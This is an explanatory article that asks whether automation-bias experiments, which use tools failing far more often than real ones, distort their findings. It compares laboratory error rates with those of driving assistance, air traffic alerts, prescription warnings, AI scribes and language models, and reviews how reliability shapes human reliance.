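# Do High Error Rates in Automation-Bias Experiments Distort Their Findings?

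## What automation bias is and how experiments measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated tool, or to rely on it instead of checking for oneself, even when the tool is wrong. Many of the experiments that measure it use tools that fail far more often than the tools most people work with, and critics ask whether the results hold outside the laboratory. The answer may differ between findings, since a high error rate could inflate one result, shrink another and not affect a third.

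Research on automation bias grew out of aviation. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. Prinzel (2002) recounts in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* that the crew had not gone through the checklist that would have shown them the wing flaps were not set for take-off, and that the system that should have warned them did not work. Investigators can establish these facts from a wreck, but not whether the same crew would have run the checklist in an aircraft with no warning system. Psychologists turned to experiments to answer questions of that kind.

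### The terms

Suppose a writer types "form" for "from". The spelling checker does not underline it, since "form" is a word, and the writer, who has come to rely on the underlining, leaves the mistake in. Psychologists call this an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the tool gave no warning. If the checker suggests changing a correctly spelled surname to a common noun and the writer accepts, that is a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the tool. Both human errors began with a tool error, which is any case where the automation gives wrong advice, misses an event or raises a false alarm. Much of the literature calls this an automation failure.

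Automation complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system less than one should, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. A driver whose cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front may stop watching that distance, and then brake late when the system fails to slow down. The term originally referred to a state of mind. The coding manual of NASA's incident reporting system for aviation describes it as self-satisfaction resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Experiments rarely observe this state of mind and instead infer it from how many failures people miss.

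Automation bias and complacency overlap in omission errors. Someone who stops looking at the gauges because they trust an alarm to sound has monitored too little, which is complacency, and has let the alarm replace a search of their own, which is automation bias. A commission error can involve automation bias without complacency, as when a person looks at the gauges, sees that they contradict the tool, and follows the tool anyway.

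All of this work uses two measurements, reliability and the manual baseline. Reliability is the share of cases that a tool handles correctly. An email filter that sorts 98 of every 100 messages into the right folder has a reliability of 98% and an error rate of 2% per case. The manual baseline is how well comparable people do the same task without the tool. Proofreaders miss some misprints even without a spelling checker, so the number missed by people using one means little unless we also know how many are missed by people working without it.

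A person who checks everything and a person who checks nothing give the same answers as long as the tool is right. Their scores differ only when the tool is wrong, so an experimenter who wants to measure automation bias by its effect on scores has to include cases where the tool is wrong.

### An imperfect monitor for the engine gauges

Prinzel describes an early experiment, run by Thackray and Touchstone in 1989, in which people did a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, some of them with an aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed only twice, once early and once late. People responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, although growing complacency would be expected to slow them down. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and his colleagues thought that the session had been too short and the job too simple, since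 pilots who reported complacency had usually been doing several things at once.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people three jobs on one computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level. An automated monitor handled the third job, watching four engine gauges for temperature and pressure. Forty people took part across two experiments, and each completed four 30-minute sessions.

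An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure as used with 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments, the pointer on one gauge moved away from its normal position. Usually the monitor detected the fault, a red light came on, and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. When the monitor failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. The experimenters had told everyone to concentrate on tracking and fuel, but also that the monitor was not completely reliable and that they must catch any faults it missed.

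The groups differed in how the monitor's reliability ran over time:

- Under constant high reliability, the monitor caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block, or 87.5%, and left two to the person.
- Under constant low reliability, it caught nine of the 16, or 56.25%, and left seven.
- Under variable reliability, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

Parasuraman and his colleagues expected the constant groups to do worse. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly meet a thing in the same form settle on an impression of it early and stop examining it. On this view, people would stop examining a monitor whose reliability stayed constant, even if it was rather unreliable, but would keep examining one whose reliability changed every ten minutes.

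People with the constant monitor detected 33% of its errors on average, and people with the variable monitor detected 82%. In the 1992 data, the groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but differed in every block after that. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the monitor off, so people had to detect every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still detected fewer faults than the variable group.

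Several other explanations do not fit the results. The variable group detected more faults, yet it was no worse at tracking or fuel management and no slower to respond. It also did not get more practice at catching faults, because a monitor that spends half its time at 87.5% reliability and half at 56.25% has the same average error rate as two constant monitors at those levels. Within the constant group, the reliability level made no significant difference. The instruction to concentrate on the other two tasks may well have lowered detection for everyone, but both groups received it, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

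In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all of the monitor's errors, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant or variable. The pointer shifts were therefore easy to see for anyone who was looking. The 33% reflects how people divided their attention among three jobs, so a detection rate from a busy cockpit simulation is weak evidence of how well someone would catch errors if their whole job were to check one tool.

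The manual baseline is the weaker part of the design. People did all three tasks by hand during ten minutes of practice, and Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992 that both groups had similarly high detection rates then. But every fault during practice called for a response, while later only two or seven in ten minutes did. The two conditions therefore differed in how often people had a fault to find, as well as in whether the monitor was present.

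### An aid that misses events and gives wrong directions

The gauge monitor could fail only by missing events, so it could cause only omission errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied both omission and commission errors, and compared people who had an aid with a separate group who didn't. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, described the experiment's procedure in more detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

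Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, which took a little over an hour in total. While tracking a moving target with a joystick, they had to respond to 100 events. In 22 events, their aircraft passed a marker on a map and they had to press a button for the marker's colour. In 56, a single gauge went into its red zone, and in the other 22, three gauges went red together; each called for a different button. Half of the students had only the map and the gauges, while the other half also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press.

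The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt on six events when the map or the gauges showed that something had happened, and on another six it gave a directive that the map or the gauges contradicted. The students knew that the aid could fail in either way, and the experimenters had told them that the other instruments were always accurate, so students who noticed a conflict had no reason to follow the aid.

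Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, or about 41%. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a report on the published paper, gives the same three percentages.

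The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over the whole session it was the other way round, as the averages in Skitka's report show:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
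| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses than students without it on the ordinary events, and about six fewer on the others. The report does not state the second figure, which comes from subtracting the other two rows from the total. Students without an aid could not follow a wrong directive, so they apparently received full marks on the events that had one. If so, the comparison slightly understates the aid's benefit. The net result depends on how many of the 100 events the aid gets wrong, a number the experimenters chose.

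On the six events without a prompt, Skitka counted any button press, even of the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed. Ordinary events required the right button. This is probably part of the reason the unaided group missed only 3% of the six unprompted events but got 18% of the ordinary ones wrong. The 41% and 3% therefore compare how often each group failed to notice an event, and the comparison is a good one because both groups faced the same six events. Skitka calls the 65% descriptive because there is no unaided rate to compare it with.

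On average, the students estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable at announcing events, when it was actually 94% reliable, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these results. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and the gauges made more errors of both kinds. This is consistent with people handing over part of a job to an aid they know is imperfect.

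Professional pilots have made the same kind of error as students in a simplified simulation. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, and afterwards the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

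### Why experimenters make the tool fail often

Both founding experiments used tools that were wrong in at least 12% of cases, a rate that few people would put up with in a tool at work. The reason is mostly arithmetic. A person who meets one tool error either catches it or does not, and the experimenter learns almost nothing about how often that person would catch such errors. If someone's true detection rate is *p*, and they meet *n* tool errors that do not influence one another, then the rate the experimenter observes will typically miss the true one by about

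√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a person would catch 60% of tool errors in the long run, an estimate based on six errors is typically off by 20 percentage points. The experimenter needs 24 errors to halve that.

Measuring change over time requires still more tool errors. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted to see whether detection fell from one ten-minute block to the next, so they needed a separate detection rate for each block. In the high-reliability condition, each person met two tool errors per block, so one person's score for a block could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the experimenters had to average over people to see any pattern. Skitka and her colleagues wanted the tool errors to include every kind of event, and six missed prompts gave them just two of each kind.

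Such designs would be very slow with a tool that had a realistic error rate. If the aid in Skitka's experiment had failed to announce one event in 1,000 instead of six in 100, a student would have needed about 67 hours at the joystick to encounter six missed prompts, because events came every 40 seconds on average. If the gauge monitor in Parasuraman's task had caught 99.9% of faults, about four in five people would have encountered no tool errors in two hours, during which 192 faults occurred. An experimenter can compensate by recruiting many more people and having the tool fail once for each of them, but would then learn very little about any one person.

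The experimenters knew that their tools were unusually bad. The 1992 report puts "high" in quotation marks when it refers to the 87.5% condition. It also suggests that complacency could still do harm if a monitor that had been between 99% and 100% reliable failed completely. The laboratory had not tested anyone in that range.

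## How often tools fail in experiments and in real work

The critics' argument from these error rates runs as follows:

1. Tools in the laboratory fail far more often than tools in real work.
2. How people rely on a tool depends on how often it fails.
3. Laboratory results therefore misstate what happens in real work.

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, both leading researchers in the field, conceded in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that such high failure rates are unrepresentative of real systems. The objection depends on a gap between error rates in experiments and in real work, so the first step is to establish the size of that gap. A gap would not distort the findings if people behaved much the same at both error rates.

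### Errors per case and errors per hour

The 12% and 12.5% of the founding experiments are error rates per case. An error rate per hour instead divides a tool's errors by the time a person spent working with it. The two rates are linked:

errors per hour = cases per hour × error rate per case.

If a machine in a sorting office misreads one address in 1,000 and processes 6,000 letters an hour, the clerk who deals with its mistakes gets six an hour. If an insurer's software misjudges one damage claim in ten and an assessor handles two claims a day, the assessor meets one error in a five-day week. The sorting machine's error rate is 100 times lower, but it produces 240 times as many errors over a 40-hour week.

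Either rate could affect behaviour. Someone deciding whether to accept a recommendation has reason to care how often recommendations are wrong, while someone watching for a fault is more likely to be affected by how long they wait for one.

A recent experiment shows how far failure rates in experiments can differ from those in real work. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation. They accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off as they left, and looked for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to breach the minimum separation of five nautical miles sideways and 1,000 feet vertically. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs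 at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would conflict. Each student completed three 30-minute scenarios with ten conflicts in each. In every scenario, the automation failed on two of the ten conflicts, which the student had to find and resolve unaided.

That makes six errors in 30 conflicts, or 20% per case, and six errors in 90 minutes, or four an hour. Griffiths and colleagues needed several failures per person because they wanted to know whether people coped worse with a failure when they felt more tired or busier than usual, and they paused the task every three minutes to ask. (Students whose automation resolved conflicts by itself took about 12 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed, though they resolved about as many.)

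This automation failed in a larger share of cases than the more reliable gauge monitor in the 1993 experiment, which missed 12.5% of faults. But it failed only a third as often per hour, because there were only 20 aircraft conflicts an hour, compared with 96 gauge faults.

The error rate per case also depends on what counts as a case. The scenarios contained 18 near misses, pairs of aircraft that came close without breaching the limit. If leaving those alone counts as correct, the error rate of the automation that resolved conflicts falls from six in 30 to six in 48, or 12.5%. The automation that only highlighted pairs highlighted the near misses too. If those count as false alarms, it was wrong on 24 of 48 pairs. That count would be harsh, since the students knew that a highlighted pair might be harmless, but the same difficulty arises with many real warning systems.

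Critics can cite A. Craig's estimate, in a 1984 chapter on vigilance, that a critical signal comes about once in two weeks in some monitoring jobs. If two weeks means 80 working hours, such signals are 320 times rarer than the tool errors in Griffiths's simulation. Some experimenters have tried to come closer to real work by letting the tool fail only once for each person, but one failure in a 30-minute session is still a rate of two an hour.

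| Setting | Tool errors | Error rate per case | Error rate per hour | Multiple of Craig's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, low reliability | 7 of 16 faults in 10 minutes | 43.75% | 42 | 3,360 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, high reliability | 2 of 16 faults in 10 minutes | 12.5% | 12 | 960 |
| Skitka and colleagues | 12 of 100 events in about 67 minutes | 12% | about 11 | about 860 |
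| Griffiths and colleagues | 6 of 30 conflicts in 90 minutes | 20% | 4 | 320 |
| One failure in a 30-minute session | 1 | depends on the number of cases | 2 | 160 |
| Craig's estimate | 1 signal in 80 hours | not given | 0.0125 | 1 |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others because Craig counted signals that a person has to act on. These are tool errors only if an automatic system should have handled them and didn't. Where an alarm catches most of the signals, the person monitoring may wait far longer than two weeks for one it misses. But the figure is a rough 1984 estimate for some monitoring jobs, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the normal rate for tools in general.

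The claim that tools fail often in experiments is well supported, and their failure rates have changed little over time. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson kept the original levels of reliability when they repeated the gauge experiment, as reported in Vincenzi's conference proceedings, *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (2004). Griffiths's 80% figure came two decades later. The claim that real tools rarely fail is harder to defend.

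### Driving assistance

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on a highway while the driver supervises. *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a fact sheet from the American Automobile Association, describes a test of five such cars in heavy traffic around Los Angeles. Drivers spent about 16 hours in each car and recorded every "notable event", which means a situation the system failed to handle, according to Carrier Management (2025), a trade magazine for insurers. They recorded 533 events, an average of one every 9.1 minutes, and had to intervene in 85% of them.

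Together the five cars were on the road for 81 hours. Craig's watcher would expect one signal in that time.

Some of these events were harmless, such as the 71 in which the car failed to start moving again after a stop. The most common kind, with 199 cases, was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in, and the driver took over in nine out of ten of those cases. AAA also deliberately chose congested roads, so the rate on an open highway is presumably lower.

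Cars that let the driver take both hands off the wheel had a notable event every 20.1 minutes, or about three an hour, compared with nine an hour for cars that required hands on the wheel. Even the hands-free systems failed nearly as often as the automation in Griffiths's simulation. These figures can't be expressed as an error rate per case, because driving doesn't divide naturally into cases.

### Warnings that are mostly unnecessary

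An air traffic controller's radar display gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close, and a separate warning when one is too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 American facilities with recordings of what the controllers did. Controllers made no response to 62% of the conflict alerts at centres that handle traffic between airports, and to 44% at facilities that handle traffic near airports. None of the unanswered alerts ended in an operational error or deviation, the official terms for lapses in control.

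In 67% of the cases where controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that either the controller must have dealt with the problem beforehand or it went away by itself. From this evidence, Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts and 87–97% of low-altitude warnings were unnecessary, even though the software had followed its rules correctly.

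These percentages look far worse than anything in the table above, but they are shares of alerts, so they leave out all the pairs of aircraft for which the system rightly gave no alert. For example, a system might check 10,000 pairs, give 100 alerts of which 85 are unnecessary, and miss one real conflict. Then 85% of its alerts are unnecessary, but it misses about 6% of real conflicts (1 in 16) and makes errors in less than 1% of all cases (86 in 10,000).

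The difference between missed conflicts and needless alerts matters for automation bias because only missed conflicts can lead to omission errors. A needless alert can lead to a commission error, but a long run of them may teach people to ignore the system, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias. Since Allendoerfer and colleagues sampled alerts, their figures don't measure how often the system missed a conflict. The figures contradict the idea that real tools seldom err, but they are not evidence that a monitor that misses one fault in eight is realistic.

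The data are old, but the problem seems to have lasted. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) is a presentation to the American transport safety board about the Washington collision of January 2025. It describes conflict alerts as common at the airport's control tower and lists desensitisation as a concern, but gives no rate.

Hospital software that warns doctors about their prescriptions has a similar record. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission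 that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts.

Some hospital alerts appear when they should not. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was meant to remind doctors to check which medicines a newly admitted patient takes at home, but it also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record.

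The 92% comes from people who reviewed the alerts. It is much better evidence of tool error than the 87%, which records what doctors did, because doctors can override a correct warning. The form of an alert can also affect how they respond. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that in one hospital's system, 97% of mandatory alerts led to the interception of a prescription, compared with 54% of warning-level alerts and 1% of reminders. The mandatory alerts probably concerned more serious problems, but they were also harder to ignore, and an override rate reflects both.

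### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor must check and sign. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a scribe in a Dutch-language cardiology clinic that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor would spot either error at once. The clinic also caught a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, which was outside the cardiologist's remit and easier to overlook.

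The largest body of evidence on error rates is an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises. Clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found that 1.47% contained a hallucination, meaning a statement with no basis in the original conversation. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. They also found an omission rate of 3.45%. The sentences came from 18 experimental set-ups, so the figures may not match those of a finished product in a clinic.

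A hallucination rate of 1.47% is about an eighth of the lowest error rate in the founding experiments. But doctors sign notes, not sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors fall independently, the chance that it contains at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

More than a third of such notes would therefore contain a hallucination, and about 18% would contain a serious one. A doctor who signs three notes an hour would encounter about 1.3 hallucinations in that time. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of notes affected but not the average number of hallucinations per hour.

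Other studies give broadly similar rates, and it is again unclear what should count as an error. *Beyond human ears* (2025) puts reported hallucination rates at around 1–3% and notes that some studies count only false statements, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. In simulated interviews about patients' medicines, a scribe that could also see the medicine packets got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, or 2%, according to *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026). Nine of the 46 were dates of birth, and one was a prawn allergy that the scribe recorded as no known allergy. Errors are more common when counted per document. When *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products, none was consistently free of errors, and all six left something out at least once.

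Measuring such errors in everyday use takes a lot of expert time. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Although the purpose was to look for safety problems, the physicians rated only 356 notes, fewer than one in 20.

### Language models on easy questions

General-purpose language models answer so many kinds of request that no single error rate can describe them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four, an original and three variants with different names, layouts or details. Each model answered every question six times.

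On a single try, the five best models were right 96–98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get a whole set right on four tries at each question, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The score for a set is the product of this figure over its four questions. It is a severe test: one mistake in six tries at one question brings the score for the whole set down to a third at best. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

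The gap between the two scores is smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes were random, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it scored 92.4%. It tended to get the same questions wrong every time. Even with four tries per question, it would answer only 97.9% of questions correctly at least once. Someone who checked one of its wrong answers by asking again would usually get the same mistake.

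These error rates don't represent ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had got it wrong, which makes the set unusually hard for models. But the questions are also far simpler than much of what people ask at work, which may lower the error rates. They still weren't trivial for people, who answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

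Results also depended heavily on the task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 97.5% of the mathematical and rule-following sets entirely right, but only 69.9% of the visual ones. Across all 18 models, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. A person who uses such a model for both kinds of work therefore faces a different error rate in each.

If someone asked one of the five best models 20 questions of this sort an hour, a single-try error rate of 2–4% would produce roughly one error every one to two hours. That rate is well below the rate in any of the experiments in the table, but at least 30 times Craig's rate.

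### Which tools the premise fits

The premise that tools fail far more often in experiments than in real work is right for automation that runs for weeks or longer without a failure. Its failure rate is hundreds of times lower than in experiments, and changing what counts as a case would not close that gap. But driving assistance in heavy traffic fails about as often per hour as some laboratory automation, so the premise is wrong there. Conflict alerts and prescription warnings are needless far more often than the premise implies, though they may miss real events much less often than the 1993 monitor did.

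AI scribes and the best language models fall somewhere in between. They make several times fewer errors per sentence or per easy question than the tools in the founding experiments, but an AI scribe may do no better than those tools when judged by the finished document. An aid that is wrong in 12% of cases is therefore a poor model of the jobs Craig had in mind, but its error rate is reasonable for modelling a doctor's checking of drafted notes.

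## How the frequency of tool errors changes people's reliance

The critics' second premise is that people's reliance on a tool depends on how often it fails. Most of the evidence supports this, but some experiments found no effect of reliability. Reliance also depends on the kind of error the tool makes.

### Experiments that varied reliability

In the gauge experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues compared people whose monitor missed two faults every ten minutes with people whose monitor missed seven. Among those whose monitor had constant reliability, they found no significant difference in the share of monitor errors detected, which they called somewhat surprising. This result is only weak evidence against the premise, because a null result from so few people is compatible with a large effect. If the experimenters divided their 24 participants evenly, they were comparing six people with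 six. If people in the same group typically differed from the group's average by 25 percentage points, the true averages would have to be about 45 points apart for the experiment to have a four-in-five chance of a significant result.

May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Failure Rate on Monitoring Performance in a Multi-Task Environment*, varied the reliability of an automated monitor and found that people were better at detecting its errors when it made them more often. Even with the least reliable monitor, though, people detected fewer faults than when they monitored manually, so a high error rate reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

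Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the gauge experiment in 2004 and also linked complacency to high reliability. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, studied a system that reported and resolved critical events while people did other tasks. People monitored it less well as its reliability rose, and those who trusted it more monitored it worse.

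These experiments concern omission errors, and the results for commission errors are less clear. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which enemy unit to attack on a map and which friendly unit to send, with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. One version of the aid only supplied information, while three others recommended a choice. At 80% reliability, the aid's errors reduced people's accuracy more when it recommended a choice than when it only supplied information. At 60%, errors in either form made decisions worse. The effect of reliability therefore depended on the kind of help the aid gave, although 18 participants is a small sample for an experiment with four kinds of aid.

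In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 193 participants. For each of 120 missions, participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and an aid recommended one of the two. The aid had accurate information and made the right recommendation on 65% of missions for half the participants and on 90% for the other half. Everyone learned after each mission whether the aid had been right. One display showed only the aid's final scores for each vehicle, while a more transparent one also showed how the aid had calculated them.

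People trusted the more reliable aid more, rating it 3.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. They also reached correct decisions faster with it, in 14.3 seconds on average instead of 17.2. Both differences held on the 90 missions that were identical in the two conditions, so easier missions cannot explain them. But people were not significantly less likely to reject the more reliable aid's wrong advice. With the more transparent display, they rejected 65% of wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid and 76% from the less reliable one. With the other display, there was no such difference.

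The gap of 11 points is weak evidence, because its reported *p* value of .02 comes from a one-sided test and Gegoff and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays in the effect of reliability. The overall null result is not very strong either. The 90% aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 of each person's 120 missions, and its recommendation was still right on some of those. An estimate of one person's rejection rate from 12 wrong recommendations would typically be off by about 14 points, and an estimate from fewer would be less accurate still. Experimenters use unreliable tools to avoid this problem. The experimenters had also described the aids to people as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", so these descriptions may account for some of the difference in trust.

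*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports the clearest contrary result. In the experiment, 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected errors about equally well on all three, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention almost evenly among them throughout. But they failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer errors when the workload was high.

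Low power is a poor explanation here, since there were 96 people, who each monitored all three displays. Foroughi and colleagues suggest that people trusted or distrusted the system as a whole. If so, they were responding to its overall reliability, which was the same for everyone (about 83% if the displays handled equal numbers of cases). The experiment is good evidence that people do not readily adjust their attention to each part of a system. But it did not compare people whose tools were all 95% reliable with people whose tools were all 70% reliable, which is the comparison the critics need.

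The result counts against a simple version of the premise, that people check each tool as closely as its own error record warrants. A doctor whose software drafts letters well but summarises test results badly may check the letters and the summaries about equally.

### Misses and false alarms

A single error rate also combines two kinds of error, missed events and false alarms. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warning systems, distinguishes reliance from compliance. People rely on an alarm, in this narrow sense, if they assume that its silence means all is well and do not look. They comply if they drop other work and respond when it sounds. Missed events give people a reason to rely less, and false alarms give them a reason to comply less.

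Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, measured both by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone. The pilots had to navigate, search the ground for targets and watch gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alarm for the failures, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups each had an alarm that made four errors: three misses and one false alarm for one group, and three false alarms and one miss for the other.

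| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| System failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots with a perfect alarm looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots without one. Pilots whose alarm missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots without an alarm, but when it sounded they responded as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms were slow to look, and after looking they took several more seconds to check that the failure was real.

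When busy with another task, pilots with either imperfect alarm detected far fewer failures than pilots without an alarm, despite the extra watching. The gaze figures come from quiet periods, so pilots may have watched the gauges closely when they had time but relied on the alarm when they were busy.

A driving experiment also found that misses keep people watching. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people supervised a car's automatic emergency braking while driving through a simulated suburb. The system missed hazards, worked perfectly or braked for hazards that were not there. Drivers were more vigilant when the system was less sensitive to hazards, and they coped better with a potentially fatal failure. However, the experimenters varied the kind of error together with its frequency, and drivers whose system had worked perfectly may also have done badly because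 that failure was the first they met.

These results narrow the second premise. A laboratory tool that often misses events should make people watch more closely than they would in real work, but one that often raises false alarms mainly makes them slower to act on its warnings. The conflict alerts and prescription warnings that people so often ignore in real work are frequently false alarms.

### The point at which a tool stops helping

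In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, two of the psychologists who ran the drone experiment, used 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how unreliable a diagnostic aid can be before people would do better without it. They fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to how much it helped or harmed performance. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability, and below that, people with the aid did worse on average than people without it. Performance also depended more strongly on reliability when people had a heavy workload.

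The threshold concerns how well people perform, not when they stop relying on the aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which puts the threshold at 70–75%, notes that people often choose to use flawed automation because it frees them to attend to other tasks. The student pilots with imperfect alarms seem to have done this when they were busy.

The 70% figure is an average over the tasks experimenters happened to choose, and it can't be right for every task because the benefit of an aid depends on how good people are without it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone can gain by copying an aid that is right 65% of the time, but someone who would be right 95% of the time alone will lose by copying an aid that is right 90% of the time.

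In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) tested an aid not far above the threshold. They gave 100 adults the same kind of targeting decisions that Rovira and her colleagues had used, with ten seconds for each. People made about 83% of decisions correctly without help, 94% with an aid that was always right and 89% with one that was right 80% of the time. People using the imperfect aid were therefore more accurate than they had been alone, and more accurate than the aid itself. Everyone completed the conditions in the same order, starting without the aid, so practice may explain part of the gain.

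Skitka's aid was 88% reliable, which was also above the threshold and fits the net benefit her students got from it. The less reliable gauge monitor, at 56.25%, was well below the threshold. Results from that condition come from people using a tool they might be better off without, and few workplaces would keep such a tool for long.

### How people learn a tool's reliability

If frequency affects reliance, people must have some way of estimating it. Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Humans Learn About the Reliability of Automation?*, asked 240 people to classify ships with the help of automated advice and to judge repeatedly how reliable the advice was. They then compared several mathematical models of how those judgements changed. The best one belongs to a family called delta rules, in which people correct their estimate in proportion to how wrong it was:

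new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the tool was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. In the best-fitting version, the learning rate rises when the tool's reliability seems to be changing. People varied widely in how they learned, so the rule describes the average better than it describes any one person.

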